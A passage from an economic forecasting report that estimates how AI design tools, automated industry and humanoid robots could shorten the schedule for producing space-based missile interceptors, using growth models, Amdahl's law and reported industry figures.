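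In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made such a check and concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Outsiders cannot examine much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). In a separate review of Anthropic's risk report, METR found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Progress is also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and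 colleagues, 2026).

This is good evidence of a feedback loop, but most technologies have one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes such loops from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing power. Anthropic's figures do not show whether AI research has reached that point.

A doubling of speed is also far short of the thirtyfold acceleration in the procurement argument, even though software research suits AI unusually well. One reason is that people still check the results. By June 2026, human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get. If AI did 80 percent of a job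 instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the job would be only five times faster. Software for an orbiting weapon would probably need more human checking than most software.

Robots are further behind. Binder, who is optimistic about them, wrote in August that current systems could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Hsu (2026), in *Frontier Systems for the Physical World*, described general-purpose robot models as making real progress but still in a "gestation phase". He was writing for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a strong incentive to promote the technology.

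Binder argues that robot hardware is already good enough and that robots lack intelligent control. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with simple two-fingered hooks. He argues that an AI that could do every remote job could also run such machines, though he does not think current systems are close to that. Even then, a satellite factory would need robots that almost never make mistakes. Engineers could redesign the satellite so that simple grippers could assemble it, but they would then have to qualify the new design.

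### Which parts of a space programme get faster

The choice of assumption changes which parts of a programme AI speeds up.

| Assumption | Gets much faster | Changes little |
|---|---|---|
| AI spreads as slowly as earlier technologies | Some coding and paperwork | Most of the schedule |
| Software races ahead, factories stay as they are | Concept studies, design, flight and ground software | Parts, factory building, physical tests, launch |
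| AI directs human workers | Assembly, factory building, planning across suppliers | Qualification tests, parts that need scarce equipment |
| Robots build factories and robots | Production of parts, satellites and rockets | Qualification tests, checks in orbit |
| Very small machines build almost anything | Nearly all manufacturing | Flight tests, political decisions |

More than one row could apply to the same programme over time. A state that began work on interceptors in 2028 might design them with very capable AI while its factories were still ordinary. It might then set up the first production line with AI-directed workers, and have large numbers of robots only when the first interceptors were due for replacement. Robots could then make the constellation much larger, but they would have arrived too late to speed up delivery of the first interceptor.

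## Calculating how fast automated industry could grow

Industry would have to build a great many robots before they could make a satellite constellation much larger. How long that would take depends on how much equipment is needed to make more equipment, which government statistics record fairly well. Davidson, Hadshar and Binder all use figures of this kind, so readers can check most of the arithmetic.

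### Two rough estimates

In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar start with a factory that makes more factories. If it contains $1 billion of equipment and produces $1 billion of new equipment a year, that stock can double in one year. They then treat US manufacturing as one such factory. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis figures they use, the sector produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so doubling that capital would take about two years.

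The note gives both amounts in billions, which must be a mistake for trillions. Binder uses the same agency's total for private industry's equipment and buildings, about $27 trillion. Manufacturing could well own a fifth of that, but the figure in billions would make its share only one part in 5,000. The mistake does not change the result, because the ratio between the two amounts is the same.

Simple division leaves out compounding. New machines can help build more machines, so output rises throughout the two years. At a continuous growth rate of 2.6 ÷ 5.4, or 0.48 a year, capital doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.48 = 1.4 years. The estimate also leaves out wear, and the mines and power stations that would have to grow along with the factories. Davidson and Hadshar make different adjustments. They expect the gain from running factories at night to outweigh the need for robots to replace labour, which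 accounts for very roughly half the cost of production. Better management by AI might then cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They estimate a final doubling time of about a year or less.

The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of about $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Binder assumes a price of $30,000 and gets six weeks.

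Those figures show how profitable robots would be, but industry could not double that fast. The price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the owner can spread the factory's cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the factories would have to double too, and each would have to earn back its cost in about one year instead of ten. Building factories quickly also costs more. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise their estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would take over the design and office work that today's price includes. They put less weight on this method than on the first.

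They are also less sure of a one-year doubling time than their summary suggests, since the appendix ends by expecting early doubling times "on the order of a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while stocks of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled in about two.

Experience would gradually make robots cheaper, so their number would double faster. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after the number of robots has doubled between one and five times. For the economy as a whole, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production. If robot costs fell at the same pace and the number of robots began by doubling once a year, the growth rate would take three years to double, which is too late to help much with the first interceptors.

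### A two-industry example

Dividing all capital by all output ignores the difference between a steel mill and a lathe. Input-output tables avoid this by recording what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting might show how much electricity, ore and machining is needed to make a given amount of metal. Other tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

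Suppose an economy has only steel mills and machine shops, each a single machine. Each year, a mill makes four tonnes of steel, and a shop uses one tonne to build a new machine, which can be either a mill or a shop. One machine in ten wears out each year.

With 100 machines, the best split is 20 mills and 80 shops, because 20 mills make the 80 tonnes of steel that 80 shops can use. The shops build 80 machines a year. Ten of these replace worn-out ones, and the other 70 add to the stock. The economy grows at 70% a year, compounded continuously, and doubles in about one year (0.69 ÷ 0.7).

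The same balance has to hold for every industry's product:

output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out capital + growth rate × capital in use

For machines, that is 80 = 0 + 10 + 0.7 × 100. For steel, it is 80 = 80 + 0 + 0. The maximum growth rate is the highest rate at which some mix of industries satisfies every balance.

Suppose instead that the economy began with 50 mills and 50 shops. The shops could build only 50 machines a year, and the mills would make far more steel than anyone could use. Growth would start at 0.4 a year and reach 0.7 only after the economy had built enough extra shops. Today's economy similarly has too little machine-making industry.

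### Binder's growth rates

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder does this calculation for 398 industries, using US tables for 2017. He adds two industries to replace human workers, one making robots and one running data centres. He assumes no new technology apart from the AI and robots. The figures below are for factories that run around the clock except for maintenance, as they might in wartime. Each row adds one cost to those above it.

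| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1 year |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Part of output goes to consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Robots and computing reduce growth only slightly because they pay for themselves quickly. If both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the 0.79 in the second row would fall to 0.46. Testing higher costs is useful because estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain vary by a factor of 10,000.

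Metal ores would not limit growth much either. An economy several times larger would have to mine poorer deposits of copper and nickel, but mining these metals uses so little capital that growth would hardly change. Oil would limit growth more. Binder calculates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's reserves. If industry ran entirely on electricity from solar panels and batteries, he estimates growth of 0.45 a year before any delays, and 0.50 with nuclear power. The 0.70 in the table is therefore too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. A state in an arms race might keep burning coal and gas for the first few doublings.

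Consumption makes the largest difference. To estimate it, Binder uses a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate = (maximum growth rate − discount rate) ÷ θ

The discount rate measures how impatient people are, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Published estimates of θ range from about 1 to 2. With θ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a maximum of 0.59 becomes (0.59 − 0.10) ÷ 1.5 = 0.33, close to the figure in the table.

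Even to grow at this slower rate of 0.32, when the maximum is 0.59, an economy has to reinvest about 54 percent of what it produces after replacing worn-out capital. Americans today consume about four-fifths of what they produce. In his article for general readers, Binder puts the doubling time at 20 months if the economy reinvests half its output. That is close to the doubling time at half of 0.79, so his figure seems to leave out depletion and delays. At half of 0.59, the doubling time is 28 months.

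Binder expects competition between states to increase saving. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years. But an interceptor cannot build anything, so these calculations count it as consumption. A state that spends heavily on weapons early will have less industry to make more of them later.

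### How delays slow growth

A new factory ties up steel and machines for months before it produces anything. In a fast-growing economy this is expensive, because the same materials could have gone into something that was already making more machines. A formula for a single industry shows how expensive. Suppose each unit of capital produces *a* units of new capital a year, and new capital starts work only after a delay of L years. The capital that comes into use today is then what the smaller stock of L years ago produced:

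capital added per year now = a × capital L years ago

If capital grows steadily at a rate *g*, the stock L years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of exp(−gL). Dividing both sides by today's capital gives:

g = a × exp(−g × L)

Since *g* appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trying values. With *a* at 0.79 and a delay of half a year, a guess of 0.59 gives 0.79 × exp(−0.295) = 0.59, so the guess is right. This delay raises the doubling time from about 11 months to 14. With a delay of two years, growth would fall to 0.37 and the doubling time would be 1.9 years.

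The formula agrees well with the full model. When Binder applies a half-year delay to both buildings and equipment, his 398 industries grow at 0.58 a year. His table also lists a rate of 0.59, but that is for costlier energy and a delay of only one month for equipment.

A half-year delay corresponds to a construction time of about a year, because builders add materials gradually and install the last of them shortly before the factory opens. Most factories take at least that long, but Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could cut construction time to between three and six months. He has good reason to expect some speedup, but a car plant is an optimistic comparison for factories that need very clean rooms or handle explosives.

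### Starting from today's economy

An economy needs the right mix of industries to grow at the maximum rate. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17 percent of output, compared with 1 percent in the United States today. Primary metals make up nearly 7 percent, compared with 0.6 percent today, and construction makes up nearly 20 percent, compared with about 5 percent.

Binder also modelled how the economy could get there, with 71 broader industries and no cut in anyone's current consumption. Machinery and metals double within months because they start from so little. Energy takes longest because it is already a large industry, with less spare capacity to redirect, and power stations need a lot of capital. With round-the-clock operation, energy doubles in 2.4 years if new capital works immediately, and in about four years with realistic delays. The next doubling takes only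 about two years. The number of robots rises from almost zero to tens of millions within a few years.

A simpler calculation shows why the first doubling is slow. Suppose the existing economy produces Y a year, stays the same size, and invests a share *s* of its output in a new automated sector. That sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate *g*. Its capital K then changes by:

growth of K per year = g × K + s × Y

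Starting from nothing, after *t* years it has:

K = (s × Y ÷ g) × (exp(g × t) − 1)

If each unit of yearly output takes *k* units of capital, the automated sector produces as much as the old economy once K reaches k × Y. Total output has then doubled. Solving for *t* gives:

t = ln(1 + k × g ÷ s) ÷ g

With *g* at 0.59 and *k* at 2.5, an economy that invests 13 percent of its output doubles in 4.3 years. Binder chose 13 percent because it is about the share that Americans now invest in buildings, equipment and housing. If the share were half as large, the first doubling would take 5.4 years. Halving the growth rate, *g*, instead would lengthen it to 6.4 years, so the doubling time is more sensitive to *g* than to the initial investment share.

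Both methods assume full automation from the first day, and Binder's larger model also assumes a planner who directs every investment towards growth. Real investors would take time to believe in the boom, and the first robot builders would still be learning. But factories will probably have partly shifted towards robots and machinery before full automation arrives. Binder mentions both effects but does not estimate them. Four years therefore seems a reasonable middle estimate for energy, with perhaps seven if people save little and construction stays slow.

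If full automation came at the start of 2028, energy output would double around the start of 2032. Interceptors that the Pentagon ordered the day full automation came would enter service about a year after that doubling if they took as long as Tranche 1.

### Faster methods

The one-year estimate assumes that robots would copy the methods of human factories. Binder thinks this is too cautious. Automated mines don't need canteens, and automated manufacturers can do without most of their offices. Owners could also bring every plant closer to the standard of the best ones. And they could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine does most of its useful work before it is old.

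Older production methods could also speed up growth. For 70 years American industry has saved labour by adding equipment, so it now needs more capital for each unit of output. With free labour, the economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as today's. A steel mill with fifty workers and few machines is a bad business at current wages, but it would be a good one if cheap robots did the work. Binder lets each industry use the best methods from any period, combines this with the other changes, and gets a maximum growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

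This estimate is better for steel than for satellites. Binder could compare only 97 of the 398 industries with their older versions, and nobody in 1947 had a method for making infrared detectors or laser terminals. Delays also reduce the gain. In the one-industry formula with a half-year delay, doubling *a* from 0.79 to 1.58 raises growth by only about two-thirds, from 0.59 to 0.97.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* also considers technology that industry has not yet deployed at scale. It focuses on energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce the energy used to build it. An economy that runs on a power source cannot grow faster than that source can reproduce. Today's solar panels have a payback time of 1.6 years in Binder's tables, and with them the economy as a whole can grow at 0.48 a year. With fossil fuels and the same automated factories, it could grow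 at 1.15 a year.

Binder then sketches a solar power system designed for fast reproduction. Its very thin panels would need to last only one year instead of 25. In about ten days, the system would generate as much energy as was used to build it, including its storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission. If the factories that make the system are also counted, energy supply could double in a little over two weeks. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doublings in their conversation for Forethought.

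The design assumes decades of engineering advances, so it fits a 2030s timeline only if AI has first produced those advances much faster. It also covers only energy. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips may well limit growth more than energy does, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. He also finds them harder to analyse from first principles. Satellites, too, need long supply chains and advanced manufacturing.

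### How a small industry can grow sooner

A state could buy thousands of interceptors without waiting for its economy to double. If it wanted 7,800 in two years, and each cost $49 million, as much as the latest tracking satellites, it would have to spend about $190 billion a year. That is a huge sum for a weapon, but only about 0.6 percent of a US economy of roughly $30 trillion.

Building 3,900 interceptors a year would mean producing spacecraft at 50 times the rate the Space Development Agency has recently launched them. If the agency's share of the economy stayed the same, total output would have to double more than five times. But the state could instead give the programme a larger share, as governments have done with other weapons in past wars. In the early years, taking resources from other industries can therefore increase production far more than economic growth can.

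This reduces later production, because at a growth rate of 0.59, machinery left in the growing sector for two years more than triples. A state that only cared about the number of interceptors on a distant date would spend most of the time expanding industry and switch to weapons near the end. Economists call a general version of this result the turnpike theorem, after the driver who takes the motorway on a long trip even if it is not the most direct road. A government that fears an attack next year cannot wait that long. It would also not want to discover during the final rush that its interceptors do not work.

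Making more satellites would take specialised tools as well as money and general-purpose machinery, and averages hide how long those tools take to build. Suppose a satellite factory needs a special furnace to make its infrared detectors. The furnace makes up 1 percent of the factory's equipment by value and takes two years to build, while everything else takes six months to come into use. The average delay is then just over six months, and putting it into the one-industry formula lowers growth by less than 1 percent, but the factory could not make any extra detectors for two years.

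Such a furnace could easily not show up in Binder's tables, which are in dollars and give each of the 398 industries the capital-to-output ratio of one of about 70 broader groups. The government's classification groups satellite makers with builders of aircraft, ships and trains. The delays in his later estimates also cover only the time it takes to build something, not the order backlog a new customer would face. His growth rates are therefore a poor guide to the supply of any particular part, though they work well for steel and electricity.

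### The weak-link objection

Many economists think explosive growth would hit a limit even if machines became extremely productive. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) compares production to a chain in which every task is essential. The tasks that people still do slowly therefore limit total output, and automating the others helps less than one might expect.

How much less depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At 0, the tasks have to come in fixed proportions. At 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy suddenly became infinitely productive, they calculate that output would multiply by:

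(1 ÷ (1 − s)) raised to the power σ ÷ (1 − σ)

Software makes up about 2 percent of US output, so infinite software would make Americans less than 1 percent richer. Cognitive labour makes up a third of the economy by a rough estimate, and infinite productivity in that work would add less than 20 percent to output. If machines became infinitely good at 95 percent of all tasks but could never do the last 5 percent, output would rise to 3.6 times its old level.

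Binder's reply, discussed earlier, is that output could grow 20-fold in that last case. This differs from the formula's 3.6 because the formula keeps the same number of people on the remaining tasks. If workers began evenly spread over 20 equally important tasks and then all moved to the last one, it would have 20 times as many workers, and output would rise to 3.6 × 20, or 72 times its old level. Binder gets 20 instead because he assumes the strictest case, in which σ is 0 and no task can make up for any other. He also makes the most generous assumption about how easily people can change jobs.

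That second assumption is the weak point in his reply. An economy with millions of unemployed office workers might still have only a few hundred people who can work out why a rocket motor failed its test. Others could learn, but not in a few months. Binder also expects that someone would probably have automated the final tasks by the time the economy had grown 20-fold. That may be true, but the input-output tables contain no evidence either way.

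In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once machines can do everything, which is Binder's starting assumption. They and Binder disagree about how soon that will be. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth in their simulation rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improved as fast as those in the computer industry, growth would approach 10 percent a year by 2040, enough to double output in seven years. Incomes would then become infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always needed people.

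These dates rest on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks in each industry machines had taken over and when, a step they call heroic. In their main case, they find that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation had proceeded half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum would fall to 0.1 percentage points. They also base their model's pace on past data, so their results don't rule out a sudden jump in what AI can do.

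In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor quotes a figure of 13 percent growth by 2040 for Jones's fastest case but expects at least 30 percent, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the gap between the two groups to their views on weak links. Jones argues in a separate paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), that growth cannot accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these links.

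Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. A forecaster who uses a one-year doubling time therefore still has to account for the chance that full automation arrives in time.

Some of the economists' weak links do not matter for a military programme. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for decades, such as running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through the night. These jobs could slow the growth of average incomes without delaying satellite production.

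But the objection is stronger for a single product than for the whole economy. Consumers who cannot get more of one service can buy something else, but an interceptor without a sensor is useless however cheap its other parts become, so σ is close to 0 for the parts of one design. If sensor output doubled every three years and the output of everything else doubled every year, the state could double its production of working interceptors only every three years once it had used up any spare sensors.

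## Estimating the time saved in design, software and factory work

A shortage of sensors would limit how many interceptors a state could build each year. The wait for the first one depends more on engineers, who have to design it, write its software and set up a production line. AI already does some of this work, in a few cases very quickly. But companies tend to publicise the tasks that went best, and a forecaster has to estimate from those how many months AI would save.

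### From a faster task to an earlier date

Amdahl's law can be written as a formula for a schedule. If the steps of a programme follow one another, and AI makes a share *s* of the schedule *k* times faster, then:

new schedule = old schedule × (1 − s + s ÷ k)

If 60 percent of a four-year schedule runs ten times faster, the programme takes 48 × (0.40 + 0.06), or about 22 months. If 90 percent runs ten times faster, it takes about nine months.

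| Share of a 48-month schedule that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 34 months | 22 months | 19 months |
| 75 percent | 30 months | 16 months | 12 months |
| 90 percent | 26 months | 9 months | 5 months |

When AI covers 60 percent of the schedule, making that work instant instead of ten times faster saves only three more months. Extending the tenfold speedup to 90 percent of the schedule saves 13 more months. Once the speedup is large, the share of work AI can do therefore matters more than how fast AI does it.

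The formula does not work when steps overlap, because the finish date then depends only on the critical path (the longest sequence of dependent steps), which can change when a step gets shorter. Suppose one company builds the satellites in 36 months while another writes the ground software in 30. If AI cut the satellite work to 20 months, the project would finish only six months sooner, because the software would still take 30. The simplest test of a claimed saving is therefore whether it shortens the stage that sets the finish date.

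### Engines, brackets and a small satellite

Some of the best evidence on design comes from rocket engines. LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, has a program called Noyron that uses built-in physics, engineering rules and production limits to turn performance requirements into a design ready for manufacture. According to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*, the company took two methane engines, each with about two tonnes of thrust, from specifications to ignition in less than three weeks. A German firm 3D-printed them in a copper alloy. The engine with an ordinary bell-shaped nozzle ran steadily at its intended pressure and thrust. The other, an aerospike whose combustion chamber surrounds a central spike, completed only one burn because of start-up problems.

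These engines were built and fired, and so were others. *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024), by the test-site operator AEL, documents a test of an earlier Noyron engine with a quarter of the thrust, and LEAP 71 has since fired about one new design a month. Bigger engines seem to take longer. Aspire Space (2026) announced in March that a Chinese firm had finished making a Noyron aerospike with ten times the thrust, which Aspire wants to use, but the companies did not plan to fire it until later that year. An interceptor's engine would also have to start on the first try after up to five years in orbit, which a three-week campaign cannot test.

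NASA has had similar success with structural parts. *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2023) describes a process at the agency's Goddard centre that goes from requirements to parts ready for fabrication in one or two days, and reports that tests validated it. NASA's *Generative Design* reports a tenfold saving in development time and cost, and structures that perform three times better. But brackets rarely delay a satellite, so most of this saving would not speed up production. Lighter structures might help more, since reducing an interceptor's mass lets it reach a higher speed.

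The same engineer now wants to do this for whole spacecraft. His June 2026 talk, *Text-to-Spaceship* (McClelland, 2026), outlined a system that would give AI access to design and analysis tools. *NASA Tests AI’s Ability To Engineer A Spaceship* (Reim) describes a small NASA group testing teams of AI agents that would develop a spacecraft from a couple of sentences of text. This is still research. *Autonomous Multi-Agent AI Systems for Satellite Mission Design*, an academic evaluation, looked at how well agents could support constellation design, but it used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1-70B, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026. Its results are therefore a poor guide to what agents can do now.

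Mercury One, from the Los Angeles startup Proteus Space, is the nearest thing to a complete AI-designed satellite in orbit. SpaceNews reported that, thirteen months before the launch window opened, the company said it had not started the design or bought any subsystems, and did not yet know how big the payloads would be. Proteus says in its announcement, which appears in ISS Tracker's *Proteus Space Launches First AI Designed Spacecraft, Sets Multiple Records*, that it went from a blank sheet to a satellite qualified for launch in nine months. One partner added a radio after the preliminary design review, seven months before the scheduled launch. UC Davis, which supplied another payload, confirms that the satellite launched on 28 November 2025.

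Nine months is very fast for a custom satellite, but it is unclear how much of that speed came from AI. SatNow's *Proteus Space's AI Design Platform Selects GomSpace for Groundbreaking Satellite Mission* explains that the software picked components from a database by their maturity, lead time, cost and performance. Choosing parts that a supplier can deliver soon saves time, but human engineers can do it too. BAE Systems (2026) completed the preliminary design of a $1.2 billion missile-tracking constellation in under nine months, and credited mature components. Proteus got a whole satellite built in about the same time, but a much smaller and simpler one. Interceptors would need sensors and motors that no catalogue yet lists, at least in the form required.

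Northrop Grumman makes the boldest claim, that AI is cutting its spacecraft design cycles from years to hours. The example in Chomsky, in *Northrop Grumman uses AI to cut spacecraft design time*, is much narrower. A model predicts what happens when a thruster's exhaust hits nearby surfaces, in seconds instead of days. The company puts the saving in development time at a factor of 100. Since a day has 86,400 seconds, the calculation must have sped up by far more than that, so a good part of the development work sped up less. Engineers who can try thousands of thruster positions may well find a better one, but "years to hours" describes one simulation at most, and a spacecraft needs many other design decisions.

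### Flight and ground software

Speeding up software work is more likely to bring a launch forward than speeding up work on brackets. Raytheon gave up its tracking satellites partly because it did not expect to finish the code in time, and faults in Tranche 1's software and hardware were later part of the reason launches stopped. In both cases software was directly holding up the satellites, so an AI that wrote or repaired it faster could have made a launch earlier.

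Coding is also where AI has made the most progress. Binder observed in August 2026 that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. But METR estimated that AI had only doubled Anthropic's speed, partly because people still review the code. A spacecraft contractor also has to run its code on the real flight computer, with the real sensors and radios attached, and get officials to approve it.

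Suppose writing and debugging code take up 40 percent of an 18-month software job, and requirements, hardware trials and approvals take up the rest. If AI did the coding and debugging ten times faster, the job would still take about 11 and a half months. To cut it to nine months, AI would also have to shorten the other work, for example by drafting test plans and the security paperwork that pushed up costs for the Space Development Agency's ground contractor. Doubling the speed of the whole job therefore seems a reasonable estimate for current AI. A tenfold gain would require officials to trust code that no person had read closely, or at least accept automated checks in place of most human review.

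For the interceptors, the saving depends on how much of the schedule is held up by design and software. Tranche 1 will have taken about 60 months from contract to regular service. Suppose design and software held everything else up for 21 of those months, with nine spent on preliminary design, as at BAE, and twelve on detailed design and flight software. Doubling the speed of this work would save ten or eleven months, cutting the total from five years to a little over four. A tenfold speedup would save 19 months, cutting it to just under three and a half years.

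Even that may be too generous, because late laser terminals and encryption devices delayed Tranche 1 by a year. If a programme can order such parts only once the design is ready, each month saved on design brings the parts a month sooner. But if it can order standard parts on the first day, the satellites will have to wait for them anyway, and a quicker design may save very little.

### How a satellite line works

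In a traditional workshop, technicians build a satellite in one place over several months. On a production line, the satellite moves through a series of stations that each repeat the same few jobs. Every station has to finish within the takt time, which is the working time available divided by the number of units the factory has to make. To make 3,900 interceptors a year, a factory running around the clock would have to finish one every 2.2 hours. At the agency's recent rate of 78 a year, the interval is almost five days.

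Suppose each interceptor needs 900 hours of work at stations. With a takt time of 2.2 hours, the factory would need about 400 stations, on one line or split across several. If robots did every job in half the time, 200 stations would be enough, which would make the factory much cheaper. Each interceptor would spend 19 days on the line instead of 38, so faster assembly would bring the first one forward by less than three weeks, however much it raised yearly output.

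Robots are good at repetitive work with rigid parts. Machines place components on circuit boards, cut metal, and move and inspect parts. Technicians still do much of the rest by hand. They thread harnesses, the bundles of cable that connect a satellite's equipment, through tight spaces. They also align optics to tiny tolerances and cut and fix thermal blankets, layers of thin film that protect against heat and cold. Cables and blankets change shape when a robot pulls on them, so the robot cannot simply repeat the same movement. If 40 percent of assembly work still had to be done by hand at the current speed, and robots did the other 60 percent ten times faster, assembly would be only a little more than twice as fast.

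Engineers designing a new weapon could remove some of this handwork by replacing loose cables with rigid boards that snap together. Since nobody has qualified an interceptor yet, they would lose no earlier approval by doing so. They could also choose materials that need less handwork. Borrego (2025), in *Golden Dome's Gamble*, describes how carbon composites and other exotic materials for hypersonic weapons need repeated curing at high temperature in scarce facilities. He argues for coated metal, which is easier to shape with automated tools but may limit a vehicle to lower speeds. Borrego works for Machina Labs, a manufacturer with a stake in such contracts. His point about curing is still sound, because a robot can load an oven but cannot make the material cure faster.

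A factory's announced capacity is a poor guide to its output. Amazon has launched satellites at a rate far below its satellite plant's planned peak, although this was partly due to a lack of rockets. The gap is larger at RoboFab, the humanoid robot factory of the American company Agility. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, puts RoboFab's output at 150 to 500 robots a year. Its target is 10,000, at least 20 times as many. Forecasters should check a new weapons plant's deliveries before using its announced capacity.

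Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new robot plant takes six to nine months in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars. This is longer than the 168 days of construction that Binder cites because it includes installing the production line. In the United States, converting an old car plant is quicker than building a new one. Ford refitted a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville in eight to ten months.

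Floor space should not be a serious obstacle. Car plants make about one vehicle a year for every ten square feet. If an interceptor needed a hundred times as much space, making 3,900 a year would take 3.9 million square feet, not much more than that Ford plant. But clean rooms and explosives handling would make the conversion harder than Ford's.

At today's pace, even a two-year factory construction project could finish while engineers were still designing and testing the interceptor. In that case, using AI to speed up construction would not make the first delivery any earlier. But if AI cut design and software work from 21 months to two, factory construction could easily delay the first delivery, and a state that had not started building early would lose much of the time it had saved.

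### Technicians, engineers and cleared staff

Most of the people who help produce a satellite do not work on the final assembly line, so it is easy to underestimate how many are involved. A tracking satellite costs $49 million. Suppose half of that pays for labour somewhere in the supply chain, at $200,000 a year per worker. Each satellite then takes about 120 person-years of work, and producing 3,900 a year would need roughly 480,000 people.

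A real interceptor programme would need fewer workers. The agency's latest order is for only 36 satellites from two companies, so the engineering for each design is spread over only a few satellites. An interceptor programme would spread it over thousands, and the labour per satellite would also fall as workers gained experience. Still, a state could not find even 100,000 trained aerospace workers without taking many of them from other programmes.

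AI could replace engineers sooner than technicians, because so much of an engineer's work consists of calculations, drawings and documents. The remaining engineers would do more checking, which could become a bottleneck, as it did at Anthropic, because programmes are already short of the experienced engineers who are best able to spot a bad motor design.

Technicians are harder to replace but probably easier to train. Denain and Rivière think most jobs in a robot factory need no advanced skills, so workers could train during the year or so of construction. Workers on a satellite line would need more skill. AI coaching through a headset could help new technicians follow written procedures, but aligning a mirror or routing a cable still takes practice.

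The delay in getting security clearances for staff comes from a government investigation. AI could speed up the records checks and reduce the number of people who need clearance. But it would have to run on computers that the government had approved for secret work, and cleared people would have to review its output. A state could save more time by starting the investigations before it awarded the contracts.

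### How many robots there will be

Humanoid robots could eventually take over the handwork, and their numbers are growing quickly from a very small base. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) gives Counterpoint's latest count, which is over 38,000 for the first nine months, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, more than three times the 2025 figure.

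Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report that a Chinese industry group counted nearly twice as many humanoid shipments in the first half of the year as Counterpoint counted worldwide, perhaps because the two define a humanoid differently. Either way, few of these machines do factory work. In Counterpoint's count, entertainment, research and data collection accounted for more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half, and manufacturing for 13 percent, or about 2,900 robots. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people. At that rate, and working the same hours, the 2,900 robots would replace fewer than 1,500 workers.

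Forecasts for 2030 depend on whether the robots become useful. IDC (2026), a market research firm, expects just over 510,000 to ship that year. Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots could suddenly do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand became almost unlimited. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Much of 2028 would be spent building factories. Making 10 million a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take some 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000 people.

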